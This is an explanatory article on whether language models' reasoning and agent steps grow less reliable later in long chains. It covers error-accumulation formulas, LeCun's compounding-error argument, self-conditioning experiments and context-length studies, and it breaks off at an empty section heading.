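# How the reliability of reasoning steps depends on their position in long language-model chains

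## What it means for reliability to depend on position in a chain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer hard questions by first writing out their working, which can run to thousands of words. In practical jobs such as repairing a program, they may take hundreds of actions in a row. Reliability depends on position if a step late in such a sequence is more or less likely to be wrong than a step near the start. Later steps may be less reliable because a model builds each new piece of text on everything it has already written, including its mistakes. But the model can also look back at what it has written and correct those mistakes, so reliability may not depend on position.

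### How a model writes, and what counts as a step

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To produce each token, the model processes the context, which consists of the question, any instructions and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. This loop never changes earlier tokens. If the model wrongly writes that 65 divided by 5 is 15, it can write a correction later, but the 15 stays in the context, and every later pass processes it along with the numbers from the question.

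Nearly all of these language models are transformers, in which each token comes from one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and information within a pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that emerges near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token. For that reason Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the written text as a form of working memory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) makes the same point by counting passes. A model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes in sequence, linked by those tokens. Recurrent networks are an exception, as they should be able to do long serial computation internally, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). In transformers, the content of the tokens seems to matter, not only the extra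 computing time. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found no gain in accuracy when they replaced a model's reasoning with strings of dots on eight multiple-choice tasks.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Early chains came from prompts such as "let's think step by step", whereas reasoning models are trained to write long ones. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the main training method starts with imitation of worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This second stage usually rewards only the answer, so a chain with three false starts and a right answer can receive the same reward as one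 without mistakes. A wrong step in a reasoning model's chain may therefore be an attempt the model later abandoned.

There is no agreed definition of a step. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, found that some studies cut chains into tokens, sentences or paragraphs, some prompt the model to insert its own dividers, and others have a second model do the cutting. Most cut at blank lines, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that this works less well for a model that uses line breaks sparingly. The choice of method affects any claim about position. Lanham and colleagues counted sentences, and their chains averaged four steps. Belkhiter and colleagues cut at blank lines, and the chains of one mid-sized reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaged about 14 steps on school word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), 95 on competition problems (MATH500) and 469 on the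 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). "Three quarters of the way through" therefore means the third sentence of a chain in the older experiment and around step 350 in an AIME solution, and these two positions probably have little in common. Some leading commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which leads research of this kind to favour open models.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The model writes a command, a program executes it, the output is added to the context, and the model continues. This whole sequence is an agent run, and a step is usually one action. Unlike a chain of thought, a run takes in new information from outside, which may expose an earlier mistake, and its actions can have effects that later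 text cannot undo. In early 2026, most stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier.

People who supervise long runs cannot approve every action once there are hundreds of them, so they need to know where errors tend to occur. The people who pay for the runs need to know too, because unreliable late steps would waste some of their money. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks consume about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a thirtyfold difference between two runs of the same prompt.

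### One mistake, three outcomes

In a small example problem, a bakery makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, throws away 7 burnt ones, and packs the rest in bags of 5. It sells every bag for 4 dollars and pays 10 dollars for its market stall. A correct chain takes five steps to find how much money the bakery has left. Suppose the model makes an error at step 3 and writes 15 bags instead of 13.

| Step | Correct chain | Mistake propagates | Mistake is corrected | Mistake is ignored |
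|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | 72 rolls | 72 rolls | 72 rolls |
| 2 | 72 − 7 = 65 rolls | 65 rolls | 65 rolls | 65 rolls |
| 3 | 65 ÷ 5 = 13 bags | 65 ÷ 5 = **15** bags | 65 ÷ 5 = **15** bags | 65 ÷ 5 = **15** bags |
| 4 | 13 × 4 = 52 dollars | 15 × 4 = 60 dollars | "15 bags would need 75 rolls, so it must be 13"; 13 × 4 = 52 dollars | 13 × 4 = 52 dollars |
| 5 | 52 − 10 = 42 dollars | 60 − 10 = 50 dollars | 52 − 10 = 42 dollars | 52 − 10 = 42 dollars |

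When the mistake propagates, later steps use the false number and the answer is wrong. When the model corrects the mistake, it writes the correction in the chain. In the third case, step 4 uses a number that contradicts the line above it without comment, which looks odd to a human reader. The model can do this because the 65 and the bag size are still in the context, so it can work out the 13 again without writing the division down.

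All three happen in practice. One chain tested by Lanham and colleagues calculated that 24% of 30% of a population, or 7.2%, owned four televisions. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer choices, and then chose 4.67%. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the same kind of test on a large scale. They took chains that had led to right answers, altered one step, removed everything after it, and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles.

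Whether a mistake was corrected or ignored is much harder to judge reliably than whether it propagated. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations, and when they varied its instructions, the share of non-propagated mistakes it labelled as ignored went from 4% to 89%. Two human readers agreed in all 500 cases they read on whether a mistake had propagated. The experimenters had planted these mistakes, and a model may be worse at spotting its own, because the weakness that caused them is still there when it checks.

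### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that models get worse as they go on can mean that later steps are more often wrong, that an error does more harm in some positions than in others, that late steps stray from the question, or that long chains end in wrong answers more often than short ones. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The error rate at a given position depends on what counts as an error. In the propagating chain above, 15 × 4 really is 60 and 60 − 10 really is 50, so only one step in five is wrong if each is judged by whether it follows correctly from what came before. If the steps are compared with the correct chain, the last three are wrong. The second method will show late steps to be worse in almost any model, because every early slip spoils the steps after it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing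 Returns*, separate the two. Their step accuracy measures whether an update is right regardless of whether its starting point was, and their task accuracy measures whether the model has made no mistakes so far. Task accuracy can only fall as a task goes on, so only a fall in step accuracy means that the model is executing later steps less well, whether because the context has grown long or because earlier errors cause new ones (snowballing).

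The damage an error does is a separate quantity, namely the chance that the final answer is wrong given a mistake at that position. If the bakery chain begins with 74 rolls instead of 72, step 2 gives 67, which still fills 13 bags with two rolls left over, so the answer doesn't change. If it begins with 62, the answer drops to 34 dollars. An error in the final subtraction makes the answer wrong because no later step can absorb or repair it. The number of wrong answers a position causes is roughly its error rate times this damage, so late steps could be the most error-prone and still cause few of the wrong answers, or the reverse.

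A chain can also fail because a late step no longer depends on the input, even if every calculation is correct. The 10 dollars for the stall appear only in the question until step 5. A model that by then draws only on its last few lines might leave them out and answer 52 dollars. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) mapped how strongly each step inside a model depends on earlier text, and compared right and wrong chains for identical prompts. In the lower layers, right chains kept a visible link to the question, while wrong ones drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours. This is suggestive, but comparing finished chains cannot establish whether the lost link caused the failure or followed from it.

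The relation between a chain's length and the correctness of its answer is the easiest of the four to measure, since it needs only a word count and an answer key. It also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to MATH500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best group and 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right in its longest group, a few points below its peak.

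### Why length does not settle the matter

Longer chains can fail more often even when their late steps are as reliable as their early ones, because they contain more opportunities to fail. Suppose that every step is 99% reliable and that any mistake is fatal. A chain of 14 steps then succeeds 87% of the time, one of 95 steps 38% of the time, and one of 469 steps less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's drop therefore doesn't by itself show that its late steps are less reliable.

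Measured results can look like decay for the same reason. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of different lengths and checked how far each got before its first mistake. On average across ten models, the steps completed before the first mistake made up 88.8% of five-step procedures and 28.4% of 95-step procedures. A constant error rate of 3.9% per step would produce similar figures, about 89% and 25%. The drop is therefore not evidence that the error rate rose with position, although averaging over strong and weak models could hide a rise.

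The assumption that any mistake makes the final answer wrong is too strict. Reasoning models solve AIME problems in chains of several hundred steps far more than 1% of the time, so their errors must be much rarer than one in a hundred steps or must often leave the answer unaffected. Seven of the models in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* did reach the right answer in 12–20% of cases despite a wrong intermediate step. Accuracy that stays flat as chains get longer would therefore not prove that late steps are reliable, because they could be getting worse while the model repairs more of its errors.

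Problem difficulty also distorts the relationship between chain length and accuracy. Harder problems draw longer chains, as the rise from 14 steps to 469 illustrates, and models get them wrong more often at any length. If a model answers easy questions in 10 steps with 95% accuracy and hard ones in 100 steps with 40% accuracy, the pooled results will show accuracy falling steeply with length, even if length has no effect within either group. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* offers this as one explanation for its finding that coding agents do not succeed more often when they use more tokens. The distortion can be large enough to reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's internal state travels during a chain. Harder problems were associated with less direct paths in the raw figures, but with more direct paths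 after a correction for length.

Chain length is also not a reliable measure of a problem's difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained small models from scratch on a path-finding task whose difficulty the experimenters could set exactly, and concluded that chain length may largely reflect how similar a problem is to the training data.

A better remedy is to compare chains written for the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models answer each question 16 times. For most of the models, longer attempts at a question did worse than shorter attempts at the same question. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), most of the effect came from questions that a model could solve some of the time, and length made little difference on questions it nearly always or almost never got right. Even this comparison doesn't show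 whether length causes the errors, because a model that goes wrong early may write more as it tries to recover.

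## Probability models of how errors accumulate

Researchers can use a probability model to calculate how often whole chains should succeed, given assumptions about single steps. This helps them check whether a fall in accuracy means that later steps are less reliable, or whether a constant error rate would produce the same fall. The simplest model assumes that every step is equally likely to be right and that errors are never corrected. Most other models relax one of these assumptions.

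### A constant error rate

If each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the answer, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Sinha and colleagues use this to calculate how long a chain can get before its success rate drops to some level s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length, n = ln(s)/ln(p). With p = 0.99, success falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999, after about 693. For a 90% success rate, the horizon lengths are about 10 and 105 steps.

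For small error rates, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can be misleading. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish. The same arithmetic applies when task length is measured in hours of human work, as in many studies of agents.

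The formula doesn't require errors in a chain to be independent, although critics often object that they are not. Let p be the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right. Multiplying these chances gives the exact probability of a chain without mistakes, whatever happens after the first mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu make this point in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) about their own, more complicated formula. The assumptions that matter are that p stays constant and that no chain recovers from a mistake.

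If the probability p that a step is correct changes with position, the probability that the whole chain is correct is the product of the values of p, and it need not approach zero as the chain gets longer. For example, if the error rate is 1% divided by the square of the step number, it falls from 1% at step 1 to 0.25% at step 2 and 0.11% at step 3. The error rates for all steps add up to about 1.6%, so more than 98% of chains have no mistakes, however long they are.

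### LeCun's argument against language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the constant-error formula to argue that models that write one token at a time cannot be reliable at length. In his argument, correct answers form a smaller tree within the tree of all possible texts. If each new token has a chance e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In slides for a March 2024 talk, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still described such models as "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

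The formula predicts that success falls quickly with length when each token counts as a step. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the probability of success halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. Under the formula, a model that gets half its answers right in chains of 10,000 tokens would need an error rate of about one in 14,000 per token.

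The plausibility of such a rate depends on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. If a token leaves it only when no correct continuation remains, then the bakery chain is still inside the tree after the model writes "15 bags", because a correction can follow. The objection about corrections then no longer applies, but e is the rate of fatal errors only, which could be tiny and has no obvious reason to be constant. If e covers every wrong token, it is larger, but the formula wrongly treats all of those tokens as fatal. LeCun's conclusion requires errors that are both common and impossible to correct. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the independence of token errors is a strong assumption.

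*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, explains a better reason to fear that errors are irreparable, then disputes it. A model trained to imitate human text learns what tends to follow human writing. In a chess commentary, it may write that a queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has little to guide it from there. It continues as if the capture had happened, and the moves get stranger. To learn to recover, it would need many examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections, and a commenter quoted in the post doubted that anyone could collect them. Reinforcement learning partly supplies them, because it trains a model on chains that the model itself wrote, including the mistakes.

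Another commenter on *Contra LeCun* thought the argument was wrong because a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The chance of being wrong can therefore fall as well as rise along a chain. A third participant accepted this but argued that the longer a model writes, the less probable its text becomes as human writing, with the probability falling exponentially. That is true, but the same would happen if one person's text were compared with the slightly different writing habits of another, even if neither was wrong.

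### Adding recovery

Miranda proposes a rival formula in which a chain is either on track or off track. At each step, a chain on track goes off with probability e, and a chain off track returns with probability r. In the long run, as many chains go off track as return at each step, so the share on track times e equals the share off track times r. The share on track is then r/(e + r), which is 91% when e = 0.01 and r = 0.1.

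Suppose that at each step, an on-track chain goes off track with probability e and an off-track chain recovers with probability r. If every chain starts on track, the share on track after n steps is r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n. The last term shrinks quickly, so nearly all of the decline happens early.

| Steps | No mistake so far (e = 0.01) | On track, with recovery (e = 0.01, r = 0.1) |
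|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 90.9% |

After 500 steps, almost every chain contains a mistake, but nine in ten are on track. This is one way reasoning models could solve competition problems in hundreds of steps without being nearly perfect at each one.

The long-run share of chains on track depends only on the ratio of r to e. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes but is also a tenth as likely to repair each one ends up at the same 91%, only more slowly. The share levels off only if both rates stay constant. If e rises to 0.05 late in the chain, the share gradually falls to 67%. If mistakes get harder to repair as more text builds on them, r falls and the share also drops. A flat stretch in a measured accuracy curve is therefore evidence of recovery, but a decline could come from a rise in e or a fall in r.

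Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to the output of models whose work a strict program can check, such as the proof checker Lean. A checker also changes the system by raising r, because a model can go back and try again as soon as the checker rejects a step.

### Error rates that rise with position

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023), which LeCun's slides cite, contains an earlier proof of how errors accumulate. It treats a task such as long multiplication as a network of small operations, and proves that the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1, or close to 1, as the network grows. The proof assumes that every operation has the same error rate, so later steps are no less reliable than earlier ones, and that a wrong value has only a small chance of turning back into a right one. The two-state formula gives a similar result. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.001, only 9% of chains are on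 track in the long run.

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, do make later steps worse. They picture each written step as an imperfect record of an unseen thought, and define the information lost at that step as the uncertainty about the thought that remains after reading the text. They then apply Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory: the less a message reveals about its source, the more often anyone who guesses the source must be wrong. For step l they obtain

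P(error at step l) ≥ (average loss over earlier steps − h) / log(K − 1),

where K is the number of thoughts possible at that step and h is a small correction.

The proof holds only if the text reveals less and less about the thoughts as the chain goes on. The bound rises only if losses grow from step to step, and this assumption more or less guarantees that they do. "Error" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that a reader cannot recover the thought from the text, so a clearly written mistake doesn't count as one.

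To support the premise, Gan and colleagues had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each GSM8K question ten times. They had a larger model rewrite the reference solution ten times, and estimated how much information the two sets shared. The estimate per token fell almost exponentially as answers got longer. It also fell within each of five difficulty levels of competition problems, which is a useful check on whether difficulty explains the decline. But they compared whole answers of different lengths, not early and late steps within the same answer. Dividing by the number of tokens probably also creates part of the decline, since an answer that conveys the same content in twice the words scores half as much per token.

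Gan and colleagues use this curve to choose an exponential form for the reliability of single steps, "for the convenience of subsequent analyses". They set the chance that step l is right, given that the previous step was, at λe^(−l), capped at 1. Multiplying these chances over L steps gives a success probability of at most λ^L × e^(−L(L+1)/2), because 1 + 2 + … + L equals L(L+1)/2. The exponent grows with the square of the chain's length, so the probability of success falls faster than exponentially.

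The assumption is extreme because, below the ceiling, each step is only 37% as likely to be right as the one before. If λ = e^5, the first five steps are certain to be right and the next three have chances of 37%, 14% and 5%, so about one chain in 400 gets through all eight. No value of λ can describe a model whose accuracy declines gradually over hundreds of steps. In an appendix, Gan and colleagues replace the exponential with any function that declines towards zero, and their main results, which compare ways of searching among several candidate answers, still hold. This version still assumes that accuracy declines, but it doesn't specify how fast.

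Guo and colleagues use a gentler, more believable rise, in which the error rate grows linearly with position. Their formula is ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L, where d is the position, ε₀ is the base error rate and γ/L is the increase per step. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the chance of m steps without a mistake is at most exp(−mε₀ − γm(m+1)/(2L)). For OpenAI's GPT-4o on puzzles about rearranging items, their parameters give an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The bound then falls to 50% at 22 steps, compared with about 34 steps if the error rate stayed at 2%.

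GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, where depth is the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle. If the error rate per move were constant and matched the result at depth 10, accuracy at depth 30 would be 47%, so accuracy falls faster than a constant rate allows. But depth is an imperfect measure of position, because a puzzle that needs 30 moves may be harder from the first move. In that case, its lower accuracy would not be evidence about the reliability of step 30 in particular.

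The straight line is also an assumption. Guo and colleagues motivate it by noting that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, spreads more thinly as chains grow. But they estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors, and they attribute the rest to an effect they did not measure. Sinha and colleagues ran a more direct test by checking each step separately, and they did find a decline in reliability.

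### Why a medium length can be best

All of these formulas take the number of steps as given. But a model can often divide the same problem into many small steps or a few large ones, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, ask which number is best. Their example is a sum with T additions, which a chain of N steps handles T/N at a time. A step can fail in two ways. The model may copy out the wrong piece of the sum, with probability T/C, where C is the hardest sum that its training covers. Or it may add up the piece wrongly, with probability T/(NM), where M stands for the model's ability. Accuracy is then

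A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N,

where α does not depend on N.

With 12 additions, M = 24, a copying error of 2% and α left out, accuracy is 49% with one step, 54.0% with two, 54.5% with three, 52.6% with six and 47.1% with twelve. Accuracy therefore follows an inverted U as the number of steps increases. The decline comes entirely from the copying error, which each extra step adds again in full. Without it, accuracy would keep rising from 50% towards 61%, because smaller pieces reduce the addition errors slightly faster than extra steps multiply them.

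Wu and colleagues find the peak by setting the derivative of ln A(N) to zero, which gives N* = TZ/(M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e). Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert function, which solves we^w = x for w. In the example, N* is 2.8. Doubling the model's ability halves N*. Doubling the number of additions, which also doubles the copying error, raises N* to 4.2, so a harder sum is best split into more and larger steps.

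Wu and colleagues prove that this peak exists when both error terms are linear. For a broader class of error functions, they prove only that accuracy tends to zero as the number of steps goes to infinity and that any peak lies above a certain length. Their model has no separate term for corrections, so a step spent checking earlier work is just another chance to fail.

They tested the idea by training small GPT-2 models on sums of this kind. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text, differed between the smallest and largest pieces by about threefold when the model was copying them out and about ten-thousandfold for the answers. The much smaller difference in copying loss supports treating the copying error as roughly constant.

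Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures fit their formula less well. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. In the formula, steps can only get more reliable as they get smaller, so 24 steps should succeed at least as often as two 12-step chains in a row, which is 0.89 × 0.89 = 79% of the time. Some of the gap may be chance, since they generally used 100 test questions per setting. But a gap would also be expected if long chains made each step less reliable, which the formula doesn't allow for.

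Other theories lead to the same inverted U. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices and shows that the error in each choice grows as a power of the number of options. There is a best number of choices if each has enough options, but reasoning only does harm if each has too few. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes the peak to training. Chains that are too short cannot capture the solution, and chains that are too long overfit, picking up accidents of the training data. Both papers, like Wu and colleagues, conclude that stronger models do best with shorter chains. Because several theories predict an inverted U, finding one in real data is weak evidence that errors accumulate as any one of these formulas describes.

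### Mixing easy and hard problems

Even a direct count of first errors at each step can mislead if it pools problems of different difficulty. Suppose that half of the problems have an error rate of 20% at every step and the other half 2%. At step 1, the pooled rate is 11%. Because each chain leaves the count at its first mistake, the hard problems drop out faster, and the easy problems make up a growing share of those that remain. The pooled rate therefore falls at later steps, even though the error rate on each problem stays the same.

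| Step | Hard chains still without a mistake | Easy chains still without a mistake | Pooled rate of first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 13% | 83% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 68% | 2.4% |

The pooled error rate falls by more than half in ten steps, although no chain has become more reliable. Extrapolating from step 1 would also greatly underestimate how many chains remain free of mistakes. A constant 11% error rate would leave 0.3% of chains without a mistake after 50 steps, while the mixture leaves 18%.

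Mixing different constant error rates always produces a pooled rate that falls. A falling pooled rate may therefore come from mixing alone, but a rising one cannot. Even a flat rate is informative if the group is clearly mixed. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, the average error rate on the arithmetic procedures was nearly constant. If the ten models differed much in ability, a constant rate for each should have produced a visible decline in the average. Perhaps the rate was rising for some of the models, or perhaps the longer procedures were harder throughout.

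Grouping chains by problem removes much, but not all, of the distortion. Two attempts at the same problem can still differ in difficulty if one starts with a clumsy method that makes every later step harder.

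## Tasks in which every step can be checked

Researchers can avoid distortions from differences in step difficulty by having a model repeat the same simple operation many times and checking every result with a program. If accuracy then falls late in the task, harder steps are unlikely to be the cause.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues give a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. Since the model is given the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the words, it only has to carry out the plan. They test Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting any of them write out their reasoning.

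All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Step accuracy, which measures whether a turn is correct given the previous total, even if that total was wrong, also fell as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the small models had all the knowledge the task requires.

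When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, the models stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they supplied the numbers and asked only for the running total, accuracy declined slowly. Accuracy fell steeply only when a model had to look up the numbers and maintain the total at the same time.

### Separating length from earlier errors

Step accuracy could fall because the context has grown long (context-length degradation) or because it contains the model's own mistakes (self-conditioning). In an ordinary run, the context length and the number of mistakes grow together. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

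When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Accuracy dropped in the smaller models and dropped less in the larger ones. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 in all of these models, regardless of size, and more errors lowered it further.

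Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A model whose history is full of wrong totals would continue that pattern. This would explain why scale doesn't help, since larger models are better at following patterns. The experiment establishes the effect but does not test this explanation. It also doesn't show how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary runs, because a model that rarely makes mistakes has few of its own to imitate.

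### Whether reasoning removes self-conditioning

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get answers right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. They also suggest that the chat software may protect the models by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that they reason about each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests that they recalculated the total from the words.

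Prompting models without reasoning training to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning. When asked to recheck the previous total, Gemma3 models did better at first but filled up their context sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without reasoning, but only because the task requires nothing beyond the latest total.

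Deleting earlier reasoning can help in one long procedure, but Pai and Xian (2026) found the opposite in another, reported in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. This takes 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call and make the calls in the right order. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 got it right, which corresponds to an average error rate of about one in 400 calls. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced a code, in some cases because the experimenters aborted them.

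The success rate fell sharply when Pai and Xian deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Moving the same text into its visible messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. One difference between the tasks is that in MD5 the model has to keep track of its place, whereas each new word in the running sum tells it what to do next. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48 of 64, but no successful run did. A pooled error curve could make a mistake specific to one point in the procedure look like a general weakness of late steps.

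The other explanation, training for correct answers, also has its limits. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. In the Game of 24, where the aim is to make 24 from four numbers, Qwen3-32B solved 78% of the puzzles without a wrong solution in its context, 43% with one and 25% with two. GPT-5 was much more robust, and one wrong solution changed its accuracy on four sets of competition problems by between +1 and −6 percentage points. Correct solutions generally helped, so the extra length did not cause the drops. In most of the tests, accuracy still fell by a large amount when the wrong solution was labelled as wrong.

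Wrong solutions affected Qwen3-32B, but wrong totals did not. This is most likely because it could ignore the totals and add up the numbers again, while a wrong solution suggests an approach to the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' puzzles, the models' new attempts did resemble the wrong ones in structure. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a similar effect in seven open models on multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context, although the experimenters had picked those mistakes at random. With three wrong options per question, a single planted mistake would match a third of wrong choices by chance, and several planted mistakes would match more.

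The result with wrong solutions is probably more relevant to long chains of thought. Chat software may delete reasoning between turns, but within a chain all of it normally stays in the context, including failed attempts. Qwen3's immunity to earlier mistakes in the running sum is therefore weak evidence that late steps of a single chain are unaffected by mistakes in earlier ones.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how much the models could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six.

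| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn (2025) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These figures are from 2025, and the companies have since released stronger models. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, its result implies about one fatal mistake in 10,000 steps. A transformer could add a list of numbers in parallel, so the figures may overstate how many steps the models can do in sequence. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. The models failed to multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed substantially longer products with it.

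### How much length alone does

The clean-history test uses the model's own task as the extra text, while Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used unrelated text. They inserted this filler between the information and the question in short problems. When the filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Filler made of blank spaces did less harm than essays but still lowered accuracy by at least 7% at that length.

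In a further test, Du and colleagues blocked attention to the filler, so the model processed the same information as in the short version but with a larger distance between the two parts. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's score still fell by 20 percentage points on school word problems and 50 on a programming test. The researchers link this to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias towards certain positions. Leading commercial models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors at any length when adding three variables from a list of 50, a task on which Llama did far worse once the spaces were added. This agrees with the clean-history result that larger models are less affected by length.

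Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put the same school word problems either in the middle or at the end of contexts of equal length. They tested lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems per condition. When the problem came last, after 64,000 tokens of other problems with their solutions, all nine models got at least 90% right. When it was in the middle of that text, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8%, while the accuracy of three of the four newest models changed by no more than four percentage points.

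The results depended heavily on the surrounding text. When it was made up of unanswered problems, all four of the newest models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. When it was encyclopedia and news text, three of the five older models were hardly affected at any length. In the older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the failure better than position does. A prompt full of unanswered problems may also leave it unclear which one the model should solve.

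A long chain surrounds its early results with many similar calculations, so the same confusion could occur. However, these experiments lengthened the input, not the model's own reasoning, and each new step in a chain directly follows the latest text. They show that longer input can hurt performance and that similar text makes this worse, but not how much either would affect step 300 of a chain.

Length may also make a model less likely to repair its errors. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long added text made reasoning models write shorter chains with fewer self-checks. Appending an instruction to check everything again recovered some of the lost accuracy, and this worked better when the added text was removed. In the two-state formula for recovery, less frequent repair would lower r, the chance of recovering from an error, regardless of any change in the error rate.

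### Which part of a step fails

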